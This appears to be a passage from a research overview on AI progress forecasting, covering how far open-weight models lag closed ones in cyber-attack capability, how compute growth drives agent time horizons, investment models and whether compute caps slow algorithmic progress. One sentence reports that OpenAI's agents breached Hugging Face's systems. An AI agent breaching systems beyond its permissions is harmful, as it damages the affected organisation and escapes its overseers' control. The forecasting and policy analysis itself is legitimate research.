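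Running the models is also fairly cheap. One of AISI's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A long attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. On narrower tasks, it matched models released four months before it. AISI regards the attack simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and they don't include the active defenders of a well-protected network.

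### Reading the delay as a warning period

The length of the warning depends partly on how researchers measure it. Raschka found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 but 93 days behind by December 3, because the model it matched, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, was a month older by then. The delay at release is the shortest warning that defenders get, while Epoch AI's averages include the waiting time between releases. Epoch AI also counts an open-weight model as having caught up if the older closed model is not significantly better. Requiring the open-weight model to score higher instead lengthens the average from four months to six.

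Public benchmarks probably make open-weight models look better than they are. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers focus more on improving public scores. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. An average gap of four months would then become nearly eight, although private tests may exaggerate the difference if the companies hosting the open models run them badly. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for cyber work at its release but still significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

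Leading companies may also use models internally for some time before releasing them. The warning period is then longer than the gap between release dates, but governments and defenders benefit from the extra time only if the company tells them what it has found.

It is unclear whether the gap between open-weight and closed models is shrinking. AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months in cyber capabilities, and its latest range is 4 to 7 months. Epoch AI's measure of general capabilities moved slightly the other way, from three months to four. AISI also cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight developers can match the large jumps in cyber capability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

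Governments and companies may be able to lengthen the delay. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the United States has tightened rules on renting chips in Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and that American developers have made it harder to train on their models' outputs. The article suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, but gives no method for that estimate. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day delay in November is evidence that the restrictions had not yet set the best Chinese model back that far.

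Whether a few months are enough depends on how quickly defenders can act. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a dispute over this. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents breached its systems in 2026. Its chief executive argues that such tools can stop millions of other attacks. A critic in the article replies that hospitals can't adapt within a week, as ransomware gangs can.

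Software updates illustrate the critic's point, because an attacker can locate a flaw from its published fix. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Defenders with early access to a stronger closed model could find more flaws in advance, but they would also need to get the fixes installed before attackers could exploit the flaws with an open-weight model.

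## How much slower growth in compute would delay AI

Defenders would also gain time if the frontier advanced more slowly. How much time governments could gain by restricting compute depends on how closely AI progress follows compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues built the model behind their estimate of algorithmic progress mainly to answer this question. They concluded in November 2025 that progress slows in proportion, so if compute grows half as fast, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete also grows half as fast.

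### From compute growth to longer tasks

The model starts from two trends, which the paper calls stylised facts. From 2019 to 2025, METR's time horizon at a 50 percent success rate grew at a constant rate, doubling about every seven months. Developers' research and development compute also grew at a constant rate over the same period. It consists of training compute plus experimental compute, T + E, and excludes the compute that serves customers.

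Two equations connect the trends. In the first, capability, C, measured here by the time horizon, is some function of effective compute:

C = F(A × T)

The second is the Jones equation with experimental compute as the only research input:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Both λ and β are above zero. Researchers' labour doesn't appear, which Whitfill and colleagues justify partly by simplicity and acknowledge is contestable.

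Taking logarithms of the first equation and differentiating gives the relation they used to estimate algorithmic progress:

g_C = γ × (g_T + g_A)

At this stage γ, the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to effective compute, could still change as models grow.

When E grows steadily, the second equation pulls A towards steady growth too, at a rate set by the return to research, λ/β. If A falls behind that path, algorithms improve faster, and if it gets ahead, they improve more slowly. In the long run:

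g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

Now suppose developers always divide their research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. T and E then grow at a common rate, g, and substituting gives:

g_C = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Only the last step relies on the stylised facts. If g_C, g and λ/β were all constant, then γ must have been constant too, which makes F a power law, with C proportional to (A × T)^γ. As long as the power law continues to hold, everything that multiplies g is fixed, so growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute.

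### A worked example

These growth rates are measured on a log scale, so halving the growth of compute means going from 4x a year to 2x. If time horizons had been doubling every four months, they would then double every eight. Starting from an assumed horizon of 16 hours, AI agents would reach 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, in about 27 months instead of 13.

The full slowdown would take time because algorithmic progress would slow only gradually. Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of this adjustment at a matter of months, and slightly longer in a slowdown. If λ and β are both 1, the gap between the current and eventual rates of algorithmic progress halves roughly every six months when compute grows 4x a year, and every twelve months when it grows 2x. In the example, the doubling time would lengthen to about 5.3 months as soon as compute growth slowed and to 6.9 months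 a year later, before approaching eight.

### Testing the model on Llama and Qwen

The steady growth of both training compute and time horizons doesn't show that one caused the other. Time horizons might have grown because algorithms improve every year regardless of compute. Whitfill and colleagues therefore tested a prediction that doesn't depend on when models were released. If algorithms stay fixed, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and the slope should be the same for different sets of algorithms.

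They used the same Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models from which they estimated γ. For Llama, they ran METR's tasks directly, though less carefully than METR usually does. For Qwen, they inferred time horizons from other benchmarks. They fitted the resulting 30 data points with one shared slope and a separate constant for each pairing of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6 percent of the variation left after the constants.

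The points flatten at the top, where extra compute seems to help less, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same body of text, leaving the largest models with too little text for their size. To correct for this, the researchers used a standard formula to calculate each model's training error and then the least compute that could have achieved it. This raised the R² to 0.949.

The fit holds across about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the researchers don't consider it decisive because it relies on only two families and some flattening remains. It also tests only the direct effect of training compute. With their γ of 0.454, a seven-month doubling time and training compute that grows 4x a year, this effect accounts for about 53 percent of the growth in time horizons. If algorithms improved at the same pace regardless of compute, halving compute growth would slow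 the growth in time horizons by only about 26 percent, raising the doubling time from seven months to 9.5, compared with 14 in the full model. Almost half of the predicted slowdown therefore depends on the disputed claim that better algorithms require more experimental compute.

An appendix relaxes this claim by adding human researchers to the second equation. It uses estimates for OpenAI in which labour has about two-thirds of the weight in research and staff numbers grow 1.6x a year. Halving compute growth then slows the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent instead of 50. The difference is small because staff numbers have grown much more slowly than compute.

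### The forecast for OpenAI

To turn the model into dates, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025, using its early tax filings and figures from Epoch AI. Converting dollars into FLOP took some guesswork about which chips the company used and what it paid for them. For later years, they used OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, and assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at the past rate. On this path, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then slows.

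If growth in compute slows, AI agents would reach 50 percent reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. Compared with that trend, they would reach 80 percent reliability on the same tasks seven years later, and 50 percent reliability on one-week tasks only about two years later.

The delays differ so much because a slowdown affects only the progress still to come. If compute growth halves, a milestone that was one year away is delayed by one year, and one that was four years away by four years. AI agents reach any given task length later at 80 percent reliability than at 50 percent, so more of the progress toward the 80 percent milestone happens after the slowdown. The forecast also assumes a much sharper slowdown than a halving. A milestone that moves from 2029 to 2033 after a slowdown in 2028 implies that compute growth falls to roughly a fifth or a quarter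 of its old rate.

The delays would be longer if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real. When the researchers let γ decline as compute grows, the estimated delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. Because the estimate is so sensitive to a slight curve in 30 data points, it is better read as a range of possible delays than as a precise prediction.

### What could slow compute without any policy

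The forecast applies whenever a company slows the growth of its spending, even without government action. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a 2025 essay, gives two reasons to expect such a slowdown across the industry. First, returns on AI are uncertain, so investors prefer to expand in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and see what each stage earns before paying for the next. Second, larger stages take longer because they require things that are slower to build.

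| What the developer needs | Investment | Time from plan to use |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

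From these estimates, Epoch AI concludes that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of waiting. OpenAI had perhaps $15 billion worth of compute at the time, growing 2.2x a year. At that rate, it would have $1 trillion worth around 2030. Longer waits would delay that to about 2035 and cut average growth to 1.5x a year. If computing power per dollar also grows 1.49x a year, total compute growth would fall from 3.3x to 2.3x a year, and time horizons would grow about 31 percent more slowly in Whitfill and colleagues' model.

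Developers can postpone the effect of slower compute growth on training. Epoch AI notes that developers could keep increasing training compute 5x a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips, although this would leave fewer for experiments. They can also build data centres faster than usual. xAI completed its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a project of that scale normally takes about two years.

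The slowdown had not appeared by the middle of 2026. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, triple what it spent in 2025, and Epoch AI expected OpenAI's computing power to grow about 4x again. Local politics could constrain growth more than construction times. Local opposition disrupted at least 45 data-centre projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to a research group cited in The Business Times' *OpenAI announces changes to how it handles data centres*. The winner of the Texas governor's election in November had called for an immediate moratorium, and OpenAI conceded that some of its projects might be late.

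### When investment responds to expected returns

Whitfill and colleagues take the path of compute as given. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the world economy, investment depends on the returns expected from AI.

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) has three connected parts. In the first, investment pays for chips and for research on hardware and algorithms, which together produce effective compute. In the second, training compute and the compute used to run models determine which tasks AI can perform and how cheaply. In the third, AI systems work alongside people and ordinary capital to produce output, part of which is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner chooses how much to consume and invest each year to maximise the value of consumption over time.

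With default settings, the planner immediately puts about 20 percent of world output into AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho 2025) reports an optimal investment of $25 trillion for 2025 and world economic growth of 23 percent in 2027. The investments are so large because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. A planner who expects AI to do most of their work eventually will pay a great deal to make that happen sooner, even if AI produces little in the meantime.

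Potlogea and Ho considered the model's growth figure for 2027 extremely unlikely and tried to make its predictions less extreme. They assumed that AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, and that investors see a 50 percent chance that AI will never automate more than 30 percent of tasks. These changes lowered the model's initial investment from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent, still far above any level observed. They could not identify the main cause of the gap between the model and actual investment, but took it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

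A simpler explanation is that the planner doesn't behave like a market. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, praised its treatment of hardware and software but noted that it leaves out investment taxes and subsidies, which governments would want to study. He also questioned the conclusion that society underinvests. AI research can create dangers that companies don't pay for, such as biological hazards and political instability, so slowing it might benefit society. His largest concern about the forecasts was that GATE fixes how much people and AI complement each other, which will probably change as AI improves.

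Other critics consider GATE too cautious. It leaves out technological progress outside AI, and it doesn't allow AI systems to improve themselves rapidly without an enormous expansion of the economy. Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), mentions that delays in moving data between chips could severely restrict training runs somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP, a physical limit that effective compute doesn't account for. The lower figure is only 20 times the training compute of Grok 4, or about two years of growth at 5x a year.

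GATE is more useful for showing how investment responds to policy than for its numbers. Users can cap the size of training runs or tax chips, and GATE's planner then changes its investment. Real investors might do the same. If a cap delayed profitable automation, chips would be worth less to them and they would presumably buy fewer, so compute growth could slow by more than the cap itself required. An unexpectedly capable AI model could have the opposite effect and attract investment into whatever the rules still allowed.

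### Spending and the size of the economy

Epoch AI instead concludes from the same large sums that investors would have to slow down unless AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. It estimates that worldwide capital spending on AI would approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. The spending already takes most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies that lead it, and has been growing about 70 percent a year. At that rate, it would reach 10 percent of world output in a little over four years, but either the slowdown or the economic acceleration would have to come long before then.

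US national accounts show that this process is still at an early stage. AI-related investment in data centres, servers and networking was about 0.8 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026). Investment in all computing infrastructure was about 1.5 percent of GDP, roughly double its average from 2015 to 2022.

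Spending growth may already be past its peak. *Proof Pending*, an analysis by the asset manager AllianceBernstein, puts it at 85 percent in 2024 and an estimated 76 percent in 2026, and forecasts further declines through 2030. Such forecasts have been too low before, since companies raised their spending plans by 131 percent between May 2025 and May 2026. But even if spending rose from $1 trillion in 2026 to $4 trillion in 2030, which a technology executive cited in the analysis thinks is possible, it would grow only about 41 percent a year. With computing power per dollar improving 1.49x a year, purchases of computing power would then grow about 2.1x a year, compared with roughly 2.5x since 2024.

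Both GATE and the argument from the size of the economy imply that compute can keep growing at its recent pace only if AI transforms the economy. They differ on whether investors will pay for the chips before that happens. Actual spending so far is about a twenty-fifth of the optimal level in GATE, which favours the more cautious view. Progress need not stop if spending stops growing. Epoch AI points out that constant spending can still enlarge the stock of chips for years, and that the chips would keep improving.

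### OpenAI's plans since the forecast

OpenAI has raised its spending plans since Whitfill and colleagues made their forecast, which relied on an article whose headline put computing costs at $350 billion. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion by 2030. In July, Mint's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* reported a higher figure, and a company presentation put computing and infrastructure at $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warns that the February and July totals may cover different categories, so part of the increase may not be real.

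The model depends on how fast compute grows, and a larger spending total raises that rate only modestly. Suppose spending starts at $50 billion in 2026 and rises by the same factor each year. Spending must grow 1.45x a year to total $600 billion over five years, or about 1.65x a year to total $856 billion. If compute per dollar improves 1.49x a year, compute would grow 2.2x and 2.5x a year, respectively. Both rates are well below the 4x a year of 2024 and 2025. Even with the larger total, time horizons would grow at about 65 percent of their previous pace.

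The timing also matters, and the evidence on it supports the original projection. Instapundit's *HEY, BIG SPENDER*, a blog post that quotes a press report, gives OpenAI's planned spending on research compute, the quantity that the model uses. It rises from just over $25 billion in 2026 to $121 billion in 2028, increases slightly in 2029 and falls below $100 billion in 2030. (The post has "million" for the last figure, evidently a slip.) With the same improvement in chips, research compute would grow about 3.3x a year until 2028, roughly 1.5x in 2029 and at most 1.2x in 2030. These figures probably predate the July presentation, since they come with a lower revenue forecast, but like the path in the paper, they show fast growth until 2028 and very little afterwards.

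OpenAI may not be able to carry out even these plans. The July presentation assumes that annual revenue will rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030 and that the company will still spend $278 billion more than it takes in. The $122 billion it raised in March could run out in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated that the computing deals OpenAI had disclosed by November total $614 billion through 2030, according to the Chinese news item *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026). That total assumes every contract runs on schedule, though OpenAI could sign more.

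### Faster progress since 2024

The model's first stylised fact has held up less well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives updated METR figures in which the time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 as a whole (95 percent interval 162 to 223) but every 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a similar change in general capability, which rose 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before, just below the study's twofold threshold for an acceleration.

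Some of the change in time horizons could come from how METR estimates them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's public data with other statistical models to see whether a better estimate is possible. But an acceleration that also appears across many other benchmarks is unlikely to come only from a flaw in one task suite.

If the acceleration is real, compute doesn't obviously explain it. Shortening the doubling time from 196 days to 131 makes the growth rate of time horizons 1.5 times as high. In the model, the growth rate of compute would have had to rise by the same proportion, for example from 4x a year (two doublings) to 8x (three doublings). But Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is about 4x in both years, in line with the older trend in training compute.

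The one-off gain from reasoning models, which Ho and Berg put at roughly 10x, is a plausible explanation for the faster trend. With a γ of 0.454, a tenfold gain in A would lengthen time horizons by a factor of 2.8, or 1.5 doublings. Over two years, the faster trend yields about 1.9 more doublings than the slower one, so this gain could account for most of the difference. If so, growth would return to roughly its old rate once the gain was exhausted. Alternatively, γ may have risen, or AI tools may already make researchers more productive. The data aren't sufficient to distinguish these explanations, which matters because a higher γ would make compute more important, while more productive researchers would make it less important.

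The proportional rule can still hold if the trend changes. If γ has settled at a new, higher value, halving compute growth would still halve the growth in time horizons, starting from a faster pace. But the forecast dates would change a lot. Suppose the old trend reaches one-month tasks at the start of 2029, three years after the start of 2026. The faster trend would take about two years and reach them around the start of 2028, before OpenAI's compute growth is due to slow, so most of the four-year delay would disappear.

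The required reliability also matters less on the faster trend. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* calculates that requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 percent shifts the extrapolated dates by a few months at the recent pace and by around a year at the long-run pace. It also advises against extending either trend much past tasks that take a month of work. By then AI may be doing a significant share of AI research, which would speed up progress, and limits on compute might be slowing it down.

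### What a brake on compute would achieve

The model implies that slower growth in compute would delay AI roughly in proportion if governments limited compute for both experiments and training, for example by capping the stock of chips. If the return to research is 1, halving the growth of training compute alone would slow the growth of time horizons by only 25 percent, because experimental compute would keep improving algorithms at the old rate.

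The timing of a limit on compute growth matters as much as its level. A rule that held growth to 2x a year would slow OpenAI considerably before 2028. It would have no effect in 2029 or 2030, because the company's own plans for research compute already put growth below 2x in those years. An early limit would also delay the hardest milestones most, because they are the furthest away.

The proportional rule is a poor guide to a complete freeze in compute, since it implies that progress would stop. Algorithms would keep improving, because the adjustment that takes months when compute grows quickly takes many years when compute doesn't grow.

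All of this assumes that compute, not AI labour, determines how fast algorithms improve. Whitfill and colleagues exclude self-sustaining acceleration by assumption and say that their model applies only until it begins. Even before then, research by AI systems could make slower compute growth less effective at delaying progress. Based on their appendix, if AI systems did enough research for the effective labour force to grow 10x a year instead of 1.6x, cutting compute growth from 4x to 2x a year would slow the growth of time horizons by about 28 percent. The effect would be smaller still if those AI researchers kept improving themselves. They would still need chips to run on, so a limit on the total stock of chips could restrain them in a way that a limit on training runs could not.

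## Whether limits on compute also slow better algorithms

If governments froze compute, training compute would stop growing, and further progress would have to come from better algorithms. How fast those arrived would depend on how much researchers rely on experiments, which also take chips. The version of the Jones equation that takes experimental compute, E, as the only research input gives a starting point, because it has an exact solution when E is constant. Set A to 1 at the moment of the freeze, let g be its growth rate at that moment, and let t be the years since:

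A = (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β)

If algorithms had been improving 3x a year, g is ln 3, or 1.10. With λ and β both equal to 1, algorithms improve 6.5-fold over five years, the same as in the earlier example of frozen research effort. They would have improved 243-fold if E had kept tripling each year. Annual progress falls from 3x before the freeze to 1.2x in the fifth year.

Only the 3x in this calculation comes from data, and researchers dispute it. The other inputs are assumed. Once E is fixed, λ does not affect the result, but β does. The five-year gain is 14-fold if β is 0.5 and 3.5-fold if β is 2. The calculation leaves out growth in the number of researchers, which makes the result too low. It also treats a new algorithm as equally useful in small and large training runs, which probably makes the result too high.

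### What past innovations required

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute researchers needed to develop past algorithmic improvements. It catalogues 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models they were based on. For each one, Barnett estimated the total FLOP used to train all the models in the original paper. Barnett also recorded the researchers' hardware capacity, or how many operations per second their chips could perform.

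Most of the totals are tiny by current standards. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Grok 4's training run took more than 12 million times as much. Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible FLOP, typically because they produce the same mathematical result more efficiently and can be checked without training a model. Some of these still need many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training across chips, required hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

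The FLOP required for innovations that used more than negligible compute grew 2.53x a year (95 percent interval 1.86x to 3.38x), while hardware capacity grew 2.14x a year. Compute per dollar improved only about 1.3x a year by the estimate Barnett used, so researchers were also spending more.

Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. A cap at the FLOP used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

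The count could be too high or too low. Papers rarely report failed experiments or the later work that shows an idea still helps in large models, so the true compute use was higher. But researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully. The caps might also constrain research more in future. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, although that is still 10 to 100 times less than developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

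A larger problem is that the count gives every innovation the same weight. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain since 2012 to the transformer alone. Researchers could have invented it while staying well under either cap, but they might not have learned how valuable it was, because its advantage grows with scale.

### Innovations that only pay off at scale

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest essay for Epoch AI, builds on this distinction. Compute-independent innovations help both small and large models, while compute-dependent ones do little for small models, or even harm them, and become valuable only with a lot of compute. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, is an example of a compute-dependent innovation. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models that had memory to spare, so its benefits weren't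 obvious until models became much larger.

Josephson's team at the University of Chicago tested several innovations on a small version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent innovations together reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 3.5. The team estimates that the transformer, which is compute-dependent, gives a gain of 10x to 50x or more at large scale. Josephson suggests that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99 percent of the total historical gain. This probably understates the share from compute-independent innovations, because gains multiply. On a logarithmic scale, a 3.5x gain combined with a gain of 10x to 50x makes up between a quarter and a third of the total.

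DeepSeek is the essay's main example of progress with limited hardware. Export controls restricted the company's access to the best chips, yet the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million on better chips. Josephson credits DeepSeek's algorithms for this efficiency, but notes that the most important of them work best at scale. DeepSeek had less compute than its richest competitors, but it still had a lot. The final run alone would have taken about 40 years on eight of its chips.

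Josephson therefore expects export controls to slow algorithmic progress without stopping it, while Barnett expects little effect. Their evidence is compatible, since an idea can take little compute to invent but a lot to prove. However, Josephson's evidence is limited because the team tested only one small model and classified innovations partly from the literature, without measuring their benefits at several scales.

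### How much compute companies spend on experiments

AI companies' budgets show how much they value experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and used only about a tenth of that compute for final training runs. The total combines $3 billion that press reports described as training with $2 billion for research. The research figure is partly a guess, because the reports gave $1 billion as one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years", and Epoch AI assumed two. Its estimate for the largest final run, GPT-4.5, assumes 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days.

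Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found similar shares at two much smaller Chinese companies that had published their accounts before going public. Final runs took 12.3 percent of research and development compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, or about 12 percent at MiniMax without the cost of training its video generator. The rest of the money, at all three companies, paid for experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites the two smaller companies' budgets as evidence that followers still have to pay for experiments even when they can borrow the leaders' ideas.

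These are shares of spending. The final runs' share of actual FLOP is probably higher, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. The split also changes over time. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI's research and development compute spending rose to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though its flagship model's final run got smaller.

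Spending can also indicate how much compute matters relative to researchers. In a competitive market, a company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to its elasticity. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use this rule to estimate weights in AI research of about two-thirds for compute and one-third for researchers. The appendix to the time-horizon forecast, which Whitfill also co-wrote, has roughly the reverse weights, so neither split is well established.

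Including staff growth in the frozen-compute calculation raises the five-year gain from 6.5-fold to about 11-fold, using Ho and Whitfill's weights. This assumes that researchers can partly make up for missing compute and that staff numbers double every year, the low end of the 2x to 3x that Cunningham and colleagues cite for leading companies.

### Can researchers replace compute?

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs uses σ percent more compute per researcher. A common formula combines the two inputs, with L for researchers' labour and α for compute's weight:

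R = [α × E^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

When σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for a lack of chips. When σ is below 1, they are complements, so adding researchers without adding chips eventually achieves almost nothing. The 11-fold result assumes that σ is exactly 1.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Headcounts came from a business database, wages from financial statements and salary websites, and compute prices from the rental rates of the chips each company probably used. They had no direct data on experimental compute, so they relied on a press report about OpenAI and assumed it was always a third of training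 compute.

One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, uses experimental compute, E. It gives 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. The other estimate replaces E with E/T, the number of experiments a company can run at the scale of a frontier training run, and gives −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

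An example with invented numbers shows how the same history can support both results. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, and companies use 100 times as much of it per researcher. Compute use has risen by the square of the price change, so σ is 2. Suppose also that frontier training runs grew 1,000-fold. An experiment the size of a frontier run now costs 100 times as much relative to wages, and companies can run only a tenth as many per researcher. The number of experiments per researcher has fallen by the square root of the price change, so σ is 0.5. The right estimate depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with frontier training runs, which can't be determined from these data.

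| Data used by Whitfill and Wu | σ with compute | σ with frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar. But changing how they calculated compute prices lowered the first estimate from the range for substitutes to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 and so in the range for complements.

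The second estimate has a more basic problem because it assumes that experimental compute is always a third of training compute. Under that assumption, the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes, and the researchers acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. OpenAI's 2025 budget suggests that the real ratio changes. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, so the very close fit (an R² of 0.98) is partly automatic. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

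### Why the bottleneck might be loose

Estimates of σ also come from other industries. One study of American manufacturing puts σ between labour and capital at 0.7. Epoch AI has cited that figure to argue that a shortage of compute would soon hold back automated research. Tom Davidson disputes the comparison in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

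When σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, unlimited labour can raise research effort to at most α^(1/ρ) times its current level. Davidson calculated this ceiling with compute's weight, α, set at one half. The last column uses the two-thirds from Ho and Whitfill instead.

| σ | Ceiling if compute's weight is 1/2 | Ceiling if compute's weight is 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x | 1.5x |
| 0.71 | 6x | 2.8x |
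| 0.83 | 32x | 7.6x |
| 0.91 | 1,024x | 58x |

Davidson considers a ceiling below 10x implausible and one below 30x hard to believe, because unlimited expert labour could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, learn more from small models and optimise every piece of code. Factory workers have few comparable ways to get more out of fixed equipment. Davidson therefore puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. But if compute's weight is two-thirds, the lower end of that range implies a ceiling of only 7.6x. Davidson could move σ closer to 1, but the estimate would then depend almost entirely on intuition about the ceiling.

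Davidson also questions how far estimates from manufacturing can be extrapolated. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, while automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them smarter. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that making every employee as good as the best would speed up progress sixfold. Long-run estimates of σ also tend to be closer to 1, possibly because companies gradually reorganise around whichever input is plentiful.

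Davidson argues that algorithmic progress does not depend on experiments near the frontier in size. Over the past decade, training runs grew faster than the world's stock of chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments, yet progress did not slow. Barnett's data are consistent with this. The compute behind published innovations grew about 2.5x a year while frontier training runs grew about 5x, so the compute for a typical innovation halved each year as a share of a frontier run. Josephson replies that leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which may be enough to reveal benefits that depend on scale. Both can be right, in which case a cap set well below that level would slow algorithmic progress more than the historical record suggests.

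Davidson also points out that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, researchers can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. The effective research input becomes A × E, which keeps growing even when compute is frozen. This doesn't change the result of the frozen-compute calculation, because the same effect must have operated in the past, when E was also growing. With λ at 1, steady growth in E of 3x a year then requires β to be 2 instead of 1. Putting both changes into the equation still gives 6.5-fold growth after five years.

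Davidson estimates an overall 10 to 40 percent chance that AI systems could raise effective compute 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. The elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, σ, matters much less while people still do most of the research. If staff double every year for five years while compute stays fixed, and compute has a weight of two-thirds, research effort rises 2.1-fold when σ is 0.71, 3.2-fold when it is 1 and 7.6-fold when it is 2.58. If compute also tripled every year, effort would rise more than 100-fold in all three cases.

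### Better evidence

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data. Company records leave out ideas borrowed from universities, and counts of published papers leave out compute. The Jones equation describes economies that grow a few percent a year, so it may fail when inputs grow by orders of magnitude. Ho and Whitfill recommend experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each team discovers. Researchers could also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones.

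Experiments probably won't settle the question completely. Only a few companies have enough compute to test algorithms at frontier scale, and interpreting the results would still require a model. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version in which AI agents replace human researchers in the randomised teams. An even cheaper option is for companies to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with double the staff, double the compute or double both. The answers would be subjective, but they would bear directly on σ, and governments considering a compute cap could request them.

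### What different caps would limit

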